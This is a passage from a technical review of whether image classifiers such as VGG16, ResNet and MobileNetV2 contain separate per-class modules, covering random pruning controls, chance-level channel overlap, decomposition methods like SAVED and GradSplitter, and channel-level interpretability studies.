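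Average accuracy also hides differences between classes. Nanda and colleagues measured these differences with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is zero when every class has the same accuracy. It rose as they dropped units, because a few classes lost much more accuracy than the rest. Modules could produce this pattern if a random draw happened to remove most of the units for one class, but then different draws should hurt different classes. If the same classes lose the most accuracy in every draw, they are probably just harder to recognise.

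Most of these tests concern the last hidden layer and tasks the network had not learned. Nanda and colleagues also found diffused redundancy in ResNet50's middle layers, and on ImageNet itself. But they tested one layer at a time, keeping the earlier layers complete and training a new classifier after the tested layer, so their results do not show how accurate the network would be with frozen weights and a random third of the channels in every layer.

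### Random removal without retraining

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, ran a stricter version of the test. They set all but a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer to zero, kept the original output weights, and scored the network on all the classes it had learned. They drew 500 random subsets of each size. In Wide-ResNet-28, a ResNet with extra channels, about 100 of 512 units were enough to classify almost all the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, and about 200 of 1,024 were enough for CIFAR-100.

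On new images, larger subsets came closer to the error rate of 20 networks averaged together. Above the critical size, the remaining gap shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units, so four times as many units halved it. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces error in the same way. Doimo and colleagues therefore call these subsets clones, meaning that each holds the same information as the full layer apart from random noise. This is good evidence of redundancy like that in network C, because the weights stayed frozen and the test covered every class. The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents the same experiment with DenseNet40, another convolutional network.

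Clones appeared only when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights, and continued until the network made no mistakes on the training images. On ImageNet, ResNet50 still misclassified about 8% of the training images even with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number, and half of those units could not fully reconstruct the layer. This does not contradict Nanda and colleagues, who required only 90% of the accuracy and allowed a new classifier.

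The VGG16 and ResNet18 in *DRNet* were trained on the same small photographs, and their last convolutional layers each have 512 channels, as many as the Wide-ResNet had for CIFAR-10. If they also meet the two conditions, a random fifth of the channels in that layer might be enough to recognise all ten classes. *DRNet* could then have kept only a small share of the late channels without any of them specialising by class.

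The last layer is unusually favourable for this test. Dropping most of its units shrinks all the class scores by roughly the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A random cut in an earlier layer also weakens the signal, but the next layer's constants are still set for the full-strength signal. Accuracy could therefore collapse even if the surviving channels contained all the necessary information. A fair control across all layers should include accuracy both with and without rescaling the surviving signal.

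Theorists call a network dropout-stable if removing a random half of the units from every layer barely changes its error on the training data. Such a network would pass something close to this control. Doimo and colleagues, who give this definition, test only the last hidden layer.

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, provide some evidence about earlier layers. They removed random channels from a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, one layer at a time from last to first, and recorded the accuracy immediately after each cut. Random cuts did no more damage than cuts based on six measures of importance, except in the first four layers, where removing the channels with the smallest weights did less harm. But they fine-tuned the network after pruning each layer, so it had already recovered from earlier cuts before they made the next one.

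Compact networks can be much more fragile. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Li, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2022) reports that removing 30% of MobileNetV2's computation without retraining can raise its error rate to 90%. If every layer lost the same share of channels, that would mean removing only about a sixth of them, since computation scales roughly with the square of the share kept (0.84² ≈ 0.7). *DRNet*'s MobileNetV2 lost less than half a point of accuracy on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with more than half of the channels in its last two layers turned off. Careful channel selection might explain the difference, but so might the much easier task.

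### Random pruning followed by retraining

Random pruning looks far better once the network can retrain. Mittal and colleagues removed a random half of the channels from each layer of VGG16 and fine-tuned it on all of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 69% before pruning. Removing the channels with the smallest weights, the best of the six importance-based methods, gave 67.6%. In ResNet-50, which started at 74.5%, they removed half the channels in 16 layers and fine-tuned on a tenth of the data. Accuracy was then 68.3% with random removal and 67.7% when the channels with the smallest weights were removed.

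They also compared random channels with channels chosen for a sub-task of 52 ImageNet classes, which match the 20 categories of a benchmark for locating objects in pictures. For each channel, they calculated how sensitive the network's error on images of those classes was to the channel's weights, and kept the most sensitive channels. They then fine-tuned VGG16 on the 52 classes alone. The table gives its accuracy on those classes.

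| Channels removed from each layer | Random | Least sensitive for the 52 classes | Least sensitive for all classes | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.9% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| 75% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 72.9% |

Channels chosen for the 52 classes did worse than random channels at every level. This may not count against modules, because the sensitivity measure itself seems to be poor. Channels chosen by calculating it over all classes did even worse, by 0.2 to 2.1 points, so the network may have some specialisation that the measure is bad at finding. The 52 classes are also a large and varied group, so their channels might include most of the network even if each class had its own module.

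Fine-tuning makes the result hard to interpret, as it did for the traffic signs in *CATRO*. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested how much the surviving weights matter. They took the shape of a pruned network, meaning the number of channels in each layer, and trained it from new random weights. On CIFAR-10, a pruned VGG-16 scored 93.41% after fine-tuning and 93.78% when trained from scratch with as much computation as the original network. They found the same pattern with several pruning methods and larger networks. They concluded that when whole channels are pruned, the shape usually matters more than the inherited weights.

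*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiments with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, fine-tuning a pruned network beat training it from scratch. This disagreement matters more for engineering than for the question of modules, because if a network can reach similar accuracy without inheriting any weights, high accuracy after retraining is poor evidence about what the chosen channels did in the original network.

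Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the choice of channels within a layer. Their "random pruning" randomizes only the share of channels removed from each layer, unlike the random control discussed so far. Within a layer, they chose which channels to remove using one of six importance measures. They sampled 100 combinations of layer sizes and fine-tuned the best one. No measure was consistently best, and the simplest, based on the size of the weights, did about as well as the most elaborate.

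### How much different networks can spare

The same experiments also compare architectures on ImageNet. Li and colleagues reduced each network to about 70% of its original computation and fine-tuned it for 25 passes through the data. The table gives the results, with ranges covering the six importance measures.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.4% | 72.0–73.2% | 0.1–1.3 |
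| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 75.2–75.7% | 0.5–0.9 |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 67.9–68.3% | 1.4–1.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 67.8–68.2% | 3.7–4.1 |

MobileNetV2 lost the most accuracy, as one might expect, because it starts with about a fiftieth of VGG16's computation. Part of the loss came from too little retraining, since a pruned MobileNetV2 was only one point below the original after 120 passes of retraining. These figures therefore measure how easily a network recovers as well as how many spare channels it had.

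The results of Liu and colleagues bear more directly on *DRNet*, because they include networks trained on CIFAR and show how many channels the whole task needs. Their method, Network Slimming, penalises every channel's strength during training and then removes the weakest channels. VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16, lost 70% of its channels and scored 93.60% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes after fine-tuning, compared with 93.53% before pruning. On CIFAR-100, it lost half its channels and its accuracy fell from 72.63% to 72.32%.

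*DRNet* kept about a third of VGG16's channels for easy pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and about half for pairs from CIFAR-100. VGG-19 could recognise *all* the classes with similar shares of its channels, so a general core, like the one in the imaginary network B, could be small enough to account for *DRNet*'s results. The comparison is imperfect because Network Slimming trains its network to rely on few channels and then fine-tunes it. An ordinary VGG16 with frozen weights might need a larger core.

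Network Slimming also left few channels in the late layers, as *DRNet* did. When Liu and colleagues used it to remove 60% of the channels from a VGG-16, the second to seventh layers kept 97% of theirs, while the last six kept only 20%. The method chose channels for the task as a whole, so this result supports the view that *DRNet* needed few late channels because the late layers are too large for ten classes, not because they are specialised.

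Liu and colleagues found that ResNets have a smaller share of spare channels and that these are spread more evenly across layers. A 164-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.04% to 94.23% after it lost 60% of its channels. The smaller share of spare channels fits *DRNet*'s finding that ResNet18 needs a larger share of its channels than VGG16, and it suggests that the difference between the architectures has little to do with particular pairs of classes.

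In *Efficient Inference of CNNs via Channel Pruning*, Zhang, Davoodi and Hu (2019) removed channels from one layer at a time in networks trained on ImageNet and plotted how accuracy fell. ResNet-50 generally lost much less accuracy than VGG-16. They attribute this to the skip connections, which give information many routes through a ResNet, whereas in VGG-16 it has to pass through every layer. The exceptions support this explanation, because ResNet-50's accuracy could drop to zero, as VGG-16's did, when the cut also affected the skip connection.

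The two findings are compatible, because a network can lose channels in any one layer with little harm and still have few to spare overall. When Zhang and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned whole networks, VGG-16 lost 2.55 points of accuracy with its computation cut by a factor of 4.3, and ResNet-50 lost 2.48 points with its computation cut by a factor of only 2.8. *DRNet* switched off channels throughout the network, so its results should be closer to those for whole networks than to those for single layers.

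Zhang and colleagues also found that VGG-16's early layers tolerated cuts better than its late ones, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because classifying ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes more use of the late layers. Their method also favours early layers. It keeps the channels that can best approximate the rest, then rescales the remaining weights to compensate for the loss. This works well for channels that detect edges and colours, which are often close to combinations of one another. Because of this selection and rescaling, their curves are not a random control, even though they did not fine-tune the network before plotting them.

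### Why a mask found by search needs its own control

Even if the chosen channels beat random ones, their accuracy may come from the search that chose them rather than from training. A search through enough possible masks can create an ability that the network never had, although the usual assumption is that the search locates an ability that training built.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed this with networks whose weights stayed at their random starting values. They gave every weight a score, ran only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trained the scores to reduce the network's error. In a random Wide ResNet-50, this search found a sub-network that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and equally accurate on ImageNet.

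They explain the result with a simple probability argument. If each of S possible sub-networks independently has a tiny chance q of being good, the chance that none is good is (1 − q)^S. S grows so quickly with the network's width that this chance approaches zero. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a related search that picks each weight from eight fixed random values. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network built this way outperformed the same network trained normally.

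These searches choose individual weights, which gives them far more freedom than a search over channels. VGG16 has 4,224 channels, but its CIFAR version has about 14.7 million weights. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026) describes an exponential gap between removing whole neurons and removing single weights in random networks. A neuron comes with all its random weights, so the search must keep or remove them together. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) finds that wide enough random convolutional networks contain good sub-networks of this more restricted kind. The danger is therefore still present for channel masks, though smaller.

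The risk also depends on what the search optimises. *DRNet* fits its gates to the network's own output, and only the threshold depends on accuracy on the sub-task, so the search has little room to build a new ability. The risk is greater in the study of jointly trained networks that found 41 channels recognising every cat picture, because its search directly reduced classification error.

Testing a mask on new images does not solve the problem, since Ramanujan and colleagues also measured accuracy on images that the search had not used. A better control is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same shape. If the resulting masks are nearly as accurate as those from the trained network, most of the accuracy is due to the search. Another control is to keep the trained network but search for a mask that makes it do a task it never learned, such as labeling airplanes as trucks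 and trucks as airplanes. If that search fails while the ordinary one succeeds, it is more likely that the ordinary search found an ability the network already had.

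## How far the channels of different classes overlap

A mask could pass both of these controls and still select a core that serves every class. Researchers compare the channel sets of different classes to tell separate modules (network A) from a shared core (network B). They measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of channels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets often have an overlap of 0.3 or 0.4, so a value in that range does not by itself show that the modules are separate.

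### The overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two classes each keep a fraction d of a layer's channels, picked at random. A given channel belongs to both sets with probability d², and to at least one of them with probability 2d − d². The expected overlap is therefore about

d² / (2d − d²) = d / (2 − d)

The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of channels in both divided by the number in either. For two random sets, it is about 0.05 if each keeps 10% of the channels, 0.20 if each keeps a third, 0.33 if each keeps half and 0.82 if each keeps 90%. An overlap figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the sizes of the sets.

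The formula applies to one layer at a time. Suppose a network has two equally wide layers, and every class keeps a random 90% of the first and a random 10% of the second. Each class keeps half the channels overall, so the formula gives an overlap of 0.33. But two such sets share 41% of all the channels and jointly cover 59%, so their actual overlap is 0.69. Early layers usually keep more of their channels than late ones, so the overlap across a whole network can look like evidence of a shared core even when the channels within each layer are chosen at random.

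The overlap also has a lower limit. If ten classes each keep half the channels, the average channel serves five classes. Spreading the classes as evenly as possible over the channels still gives an average overlap of 0.29, barely below chance. The ten sets can be completely separate only if each class keeps at most a tenth of the channels.

Averages can also hide modules that serve groups of classes. Suppose five animal classes all use one half of a layer and five vehicle classes all use the other half. The overlap is 1 within each group and 0 between the groups, so the average over all pairs is 0.44, which is above chance even though the layer consists of two separate modules. Reporting similar and dissimilar pairs of classes separately is therefore more informative.

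### Estimating the overlap in VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2

*DRNet* does not report how much the channel sets overlap in its three main networks, but its CIFAR-100 averages for two and three classes allow a rough estimate, which is calculated here and does not appear in the paper. The estimate relies on the union rule, under which a channel runs if at least one class in the sub-task needs it. If classes share most of their channels, adding a third class to a pair will switch on few new ones.

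Suppose each class uses a fraction p of the channels, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the other classes. Two classes then leave (1 − p)² of the channels off, and three leave (1 − p)³ off. VGG16 runs 48.6% of its channels for two classes, so (1 − p)² is 0.514 and p is about 0.28. At that value of p, three classes should need about 63% of the channels, but VGG16 runs 54.9%.

| Network or layer | Running for two classes | Expected for three, by chance | Actual for three |
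|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 48.6% | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| ResNet18 | 63.1% | 77.6% | 74.5% |
| MobileNetV2, 320-channel layer | 36.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| MobileNetV2, 1,280-channel layer | 12.7% | 18.4% | 18.4% |

VGG16 is eight percentage points below the chance figure, so its classes share more channels than they would if each class's channels were chosen independently. In a simple model that fits its numbers, 33% of the channels form a core that runs for every class, and each class adds another 8% at random. Two classes would overlap by 0.70, compared with 0.26 by chance for sets of that size. The same model gives ResNet18 a core of 23% and an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.30 by chance. Both MobileNetV2 layers are within one point of the chance figure, so the model can fit them without a core.

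VGG16's core may consist mostly of its early layers. The first seven of its 13 convolutional layers contain 27% of its channels. If those layers always ran in full and the channels in the other six were selected independently for each class, three classes would run 56.8% of the channels, close to the actual 54.9%. *DRNet* found that more channels run in VGG16's early layers, at least for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Most of the apparent sharing could therefore come from edge and colour detectors that every class uses, with little more than chance overlap in later layers. Each MobileNetV2 figure describes a single layer, so it avoids this problem but is not directly comparable with the figures for whole networks.

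The calculation measures how evenly the classes spread their use over the channels, so a match with chance can occur even if classes do not pick their channels at random. In MobileNetV2's wide layer, each class uses about 84 of the 1,280 channels, so the average channel is used by six or seven of the 100 classes. The averages would be the same whether those were similar classes that share a feature such as wheels or an arbitrary handful. The averages are still evidence against both a large shared core in this layer and a separate module for every class.

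The estimate assumes that *DRNet* used one threshold for pairs and for sets of three. In its CIFAR-10 results, VGG16 ran 33% of its channels for two classes and 50% for three, which is more than the 45% expected by chance. With ten classes and one threshold, the average over all sets of three could not exceed about 47%, however the classes shared channels. So either the sub-tasks tested were unrepresentative or the threshold was lower for some of them, as it was for cats and dogs. The CIFAR-100 averages are more reliable because they come from 200 random pairs and 200 random sets of three, but they too would be misleading if the threshold varied.

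*DRNet* measures overlap directly only in a five-layer network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It counts a channel as important for a digit if its average gate value is above zero. The digit 1 had little overlap with any other digit, while 2 overlapped strongly with 5, 6 with 9, and 7 with 9. According to the paper, these pairs overlap because a flipped 5 looks like a 2, a rotated 6 is a 9, and a 9 without its loop resembles a 7.

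One would expect this pattern if channels detect shapes that some digits share. However, flips and rotations are not a convincing explanation, because a filter that matches a slanted stroke doesn't generally match the same stroke upside down. The digit 1 might also stand out only because it is simple and needs few channels, since unequal set sizes limit how high the IoU can be. Dividing the number of shared channels by the size of the smaller set, as Csordás and colleagues did, would show whether this is the case.

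### A test that requires both agreement and low overlap

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal test, called SAVED, of whether a trained classifier can be split into one part per class. Together, the parts must give nearly the same answers as the original network on borderline inputs, where a small change could alter the answer. The parts must also differ from one another and be clearly smaller than the whole network.

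Agreement with the full network and low overlap between the classes' channels are each easy to achieve without the other. Ten complete copies of the network would agree with it perfectly, and ten small random sets of its channels might barely overlap. Lee and colleagues focus on borderline inputs because two classifiers can have similar accuracy and still disagree on difficult cases. Most test images are easy, so an average over all of them can hide those disagreements.

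The procedure has four steps:

1. Make one part for each class. At first every part is the whole network, and it outputs the score for its own class and the highest score among the others. The combined classifier picks the class whose part gives its own class the highest score, so its answers match the original's exactly.
2. Create borderline inputs. The method alters an input until the network's answer changes, then repeatedly halves the gap between the original and altered versions, always keeping two points with different answers.
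3. Learn a mask for each part with the weights frozen. The search uses both ordinary and borderline inputs, and it minimises classification error plus a penalty that pushes each part towards half its original size. It normally switches off whole neurons or channels.
4. Recombine the masked parts and check both conditions.

For the final check, Lee and colleagues take the 20% of inputs on which the original network's top two scores are closest. The combined parts may disagree with the original on at most 10% of these inputs, after an allowance for sampling error. No two parts may overlap by more than 0.5, and each part must drop at least 30% of the units.

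BERT, a language model, passed when sorting text into the 14 categories of DBPedia-14 but failed when sorting news stories into the four categories of AG News. The highest overlap between any two parts was similar on both tasks, at 0.363 for DBPedia-14 and 0.395 for AG News. However, the combined parts disagreed with the original on 5.2% of the borderline inputs for DBPedia-14 (6.4% with the allowance) and 21.3% for AG News (24.7% with the allowance). The tasks differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the number of categories, so Lee and colleagues do not claim to know why BERT passed on only one.

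The overlap of 0.363 is weak evidence that the parts are separate, because two random parts that each keep half the units would have an overlap of 0.333. With 14 classes, spreading parts of that size as evenly as possible over the units would still give an average overlap of 0.30. The limit of 0.5 is even looser, since it allows two parts to share two thirds of their units. Random masks of this size would easily meet the overlap condition, although they might fail on agreement.

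The agreement condition also applies to the combined classifier, not to each part. When tested alone, the part for one DBPedia category disagreed with the original on 50.7% of borderline inputs, compared with 1.7% for the best part. The final answer was still usually right because the other parts compensated. That is enough for a working classifier, but a module for a class should be able to recognise that class by itself.

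On DBPedia-14, Lee and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the parts, removing half the network each time. Wanda ranks weights by their size and by how active their inputs are. Mutual-information pruning ranks neurons by how much their activity reveals about the correct category.

| Method | Disagreement on borderline inputs | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, starting with no preference among neurons | 5.2% | 0.363 |
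| Learned masks, starting with a preference for large weights | 12.7% | 0.922 |
| Wanda, removing single weights | 1.0% | 0.994 |
| Wanda, removing whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.989 |
| Mutual information, removing whole neurons | 34.9% | 0.867 |

When Wanda removed individual weights, the resulting parts disagreed with the original network on only 0.97% of borderline inputs, the best result in the table. The 14 parts had an overlap of 0.994, so nearly the same half of the weights served every category, as in network B. Lee and colleagues treat this as a failed decomposition because it is one smaller network used 14 times. The high overlap is partly due to the method, because a weight's size is the same for every category. But the low disagreement shows that a single shared half is enough for all 14 categories.

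The two rows for learned masks use the same network, task and training objective and differ only in where the search starts, yet the highest overlap rises from 0.363 to 0.922. The low-overlap masks also agreed better with the original network, so the two solutions are not equally good. Still, overlap clearly depends on the starting point as well as on how the network works.

Lee and colleagues do not report repeating the search for the *same* category from neutral starting points, swapping masks between categories, or testing random halves. If masks for the same category also overlapped by only 0.36, the network would look more like C than A. However, Wanda and mutual-information pruning fail on whole neurons, which shows that not every half of the neurons works.

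Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed SAVED on CIFAR-10. ResNet-34 is a deeper relative of ResNet18, and DeiT-small is a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Masks over whole channels or neurons produced parts that overlapped little, but their answers differed too often from the original network's. Masks over single weights could preserve the answers, but only when the parts overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues found this trade-off at every sparsity level and starting point they tried. They conclude that image classifiers spread information about each class over many shared features, while BERT keeps more of it in separate places.

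Network B would produce this trade-off, since its parts can work only if they all include the core. The trade-off counts against network A and against a simple version of network C, in which separate sets of duplicates should work equally well. But the paper reports only whether the image classifiers passed or failed, without disagreement or overlap figures, so we can't tell whether they narrowly missed the limits. The contrast with language is also uncertain, because BERT failed one of its two tasks in the same way.

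ResNet-34 may have failed partly because of how the method handles skip connections. These add the outputs of different layers together, so the method has to remove matching channels from all the layers involved and cannot choose channels freely in each one. BERT does not have this problem, because the method prunes internal layers whose size can change without affecting the rest of the network. DeiT-small, also a transformer, came closer to passing than ResNet-34 but still failed, so skip connections are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

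The failure is consistent with *DRNet*'s high accuracy on pairs of classes, because SAVED requires the parts to distinguish all ten classes and tests them only on the hardest inputs. ResNet18 could keep 98% accuracy on airplanes and trucks even if running only its chosen channels changed many of its answers on borderline inputs.

### Cutting a trained classifier into one module per class

Several groups of software engineers have split trained classifiers into modules that each recognise one class. A developer could then reuse or replace one module without retraining the rest. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, did this with dense networks, which have no convolutional layers. They used four sets of small images, including MNIST, and the recombined modules were at least as accurate as ordinary networks.

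*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2021) extended the method to ResNets. The method runs training images of one class through the network and drops every unit that stays at zero for all of them. A unit is one position in a channel's map, not a whole channel. Dropping these units doesn't change the network's output on those images, because a zero adds nothing to the next layer. A module with only the remaining units would accept almost any image as its own class, so the method restores units that are active for a sample of images from other classes. It also merges the outputs for all the other classes into a single "not this class" output.

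Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the recombined modules were on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. Pan and Rajan also report an average overlap of 0.63, but this is between each module and the whole network, not between modules. Since a module is essentially a part of the network, the figure is roughly the share of the network that it keeps. Any two modules of that size must have at least 26% of the network in common, and if their parts were chosen at random, their expected overlap would be 0.46.

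Smaller modules could be much less accurate. Pan and Rajan tried two versions of the method on a ResNet-32 that scored 31.8% on 200 ImageNet classes. Modules that kept about 33% of the network scored 21.0% when recombined, while those that kept about 72% scored 31.5%. This resembles the trade-off that Lee and colleagues found, although the two versions differ in more than module size.

Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, removed whole channels instead. They developed two methods and left the weights of the original channels frozen in both. CNNSplitter uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best masks found so far. It scores a set of modules by

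0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × average difference between modules

where the difference is one minus the overlap. GradSplitter adjusts the masks by gradient descent, as SAVED does, and penalises the share of channels kept. It also trains a small new output stage with 11 neurons for each module.

The table shows accuracy on all ten classes after recombination, with the average share of channels in each module. SimCNN is a plain network similar to VGG16, ResCNN has skip connections, and SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs.

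| Network and images | Original accuracy | CNNSplitter: accuracy (channels kept) | GradSplitter: accuracy (channels kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 86.07% (62%) | 88.90% (41%) |
| SimCNN, SVHN | 95.41% | 93.85% (53%) | 95.67% (35%) |
| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.41% | 85.64% (58%) | 89.08% (41%) |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 95.06% | 93.52% (54%) | 94.70% (30%) |
| Average | 92.66% | 89.77% (57%) | 92.09% (37%) |

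GradSplitter lost 0.58 points of accuracy on average, compared with 2.89 for CNNSplitter, and its modules were smaller. In a larger experiment with 60 networks, GradSplitter's modules kept 44% of the channels on average and lost 0.40 points. This is a stronger result than accuracy on pairs of classes, because the modules had to distinguish all ten classes together.

The sizes of the modules limit how separate they can be. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 modules keeps 41% of SimCNN's channels, so the average channel belongs to about four modules. Two random modules of that size would overlap by 0.26, and the lowest possible average over all pairs is about 0.21. CNNSplitter's modules on the same network are larger, and two random modules of their size would overlap by 0.45. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) lists substantial weight overlap between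 modules among the shortcomings of earlier methods.

GradSplitter also kept more channels than CNNSplitter in SimCNN's first six layers and fewer in its last seven. Qi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain GradSplitter's better accuracy, because early layers detect general features that all classes need. GradSplitter's modules therefore probably share more channels in early layers than in late ones, as the classes in VGG16 seem to do.

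### Whether usable modules mean that the network was modular

Qi and colleagues show that their modules work outside the original network. They trained ten SimCNNs on different samples of CIFAR-10, split each into modules, and picked the best available module for every class. The combination scored 86.26%, while the best of the ten original networks scored 81.01%. They also paired modules for CIFAR-10 classes with modules for SVHN digits to build classifiers for new two-class tasks. The classifiers built from SimCNN modules scored 97.10% on average, compared with 99.75% for networks trained for each task.

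A module can be useful in this way without being a separate part of the network. When Qi and colleagues set GradSplitter's penalty on channels too high, removing channels reduced accuracy so much that the method selected modules with all their channels. Each module was then a complete copy of SimCNN with its own small output stage. The ten copies scored 89.66%, better than any of the smaller modules, and they would be just as easy to reuse or replace, although they overlap completely.

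The new output stages also account for some of the accuracy. Qi and colleagues explain that a masked network for one class may assign every image to that class, because the original output layer relied on channels that the mask turns off. The new stage corrects this bias by learning how the masked network's ten scores relate to the right answer. CNNSplitter has no such stage, so it is a purer test of what the original network contained, and it lost five times as much accuracy.

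A comparison in CNNSplitter suggests that the choice of channels matters more in some networks than in others. To make the search manageable, the method normally groups channels by how strongly they respond to a class and switches whole groups on or off. When the groups were random instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.07% to 36.50% in SimCNN, but only from 85.64% to 84.20% in ResCNN. Many different sets of channels seem to work almost equally well in ResCNN, as in network C. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that skip connections make single-layer cuts less harmful. SimCNN's low score is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed good masks.

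The overlap between modules also depends on what their designers want. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, deliberately made modules share as many weights as possible, so that a combination of several modules would stay small. They learned a mask over single weights for each class, with the trained weights frozen. An ordinary search, they note, tends to pick different weights for different classes. They therefore started every class's search from the same scores and added a penalty for moving away from the average score across classes:

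classification error + α · average distance from the shared scores

Here α controls how strongly the search favours sharing. CNNSplitter instead rewards differences between modules. Both methods produce working modules for plain networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with VGG16 and the other with the similar SimCNN. If such a network allows both solutions, the overlap that either method produces is weak evidence of how the original network divided up its work.

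Splitting a network also makes its modules look more independent than they were in the original. Each module gets its own copy of the channels it needs, so deleting the cat module cannot damage the dog module. In the original network, the two modules would use the same copy of any channel they share. At GradSplitter's module sizes, the average channel serves about four classes, so deleting all the cat module's channels from the original network would remove many that other classes use.

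## What single channels respond to, and how much one channel matters

Two classes may share a channel because it detects something they have in common, such as the fur of cats and dogs. Overlap figures cannot confirm this because they count channels without measuring what each one responds to. Researchers investigate this by comparing a channel's responses with labelled pictures, or by switching the channel off and recording which classes the network recognises less accurately.

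### Giving a channel a name

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, match channels to concepts automatically. They assembled a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show it. The method leaves the network unchanged and takes each channel in turn:

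1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's map for each one.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions for every concept. Name the channel after the best match, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

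The score is again an IoU, but it compares areas of the image instead of sets of channels.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the concept covers as much area as the channel's marked region, the channel can pass with only 8% of that region on the concept, though this is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. A channel that closely matches a large concept can also score low. If sky fills 10% of all pixels, a channel that responds strongly only to sky cannot score above 0.05, because its marked region covers only 0.5% of all pixels.

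Raters found the names more convincing in late layers than in early ones. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, they agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 channels, or 76%. For those channels, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human-written ones.

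The share of channels with a clear meaning was somewhat lower in one VGG layer, at 62%. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) cites a count by Molnar in which 193 of the layer's 512 channels were not interpretable. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared architectures by the number of *distinct* concepts that their channels matched. ResNet-152 matched the most, but its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, four times as many as VGG16's. VGG16 matched the most relative to its number of channels.

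Several channels often have the same name, but they need not be duplicates like those in the imaginary network C. They can respond to different-looking versions of the same object. Extra channels can also add new concepts. When Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, it matched many more distinct concepts. Accuracy barely changed, so the network evidently did not need the extra detectors for its task. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few new concepts.

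### Removing a scene's most important channels

Knowing what a channel responds to does not show whether the network uses it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined both in a VGG16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels in its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One channel picked out airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as airfields and runways. This channel alone could tell airplanes from the other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, even though the area where it was active overlapped little with the airplanes in the images (an IoU of 0.09).

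Bau and colleagues then set one channel at a time to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four channels that mattered most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four together lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for the 20 most important channels, which they ranked on training images and tested on new ones.

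| Channels running in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| None (guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing each scene's own top 20 channels reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

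This result is closer to network A than to network B, with its shared core, or network C, with its spare copies, neither of which would behave like this. But the 20 channels also help with scenes other than ski resorts. With 100 test images per scene, the fall in accuracy from 53.3% to 52.6% represents about 250 extra mistakes, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them. Some sharing is unavoidable, because the top-20 lists for 365 scenes have 7,300 places in total, so the average channel appears in 14 of them.

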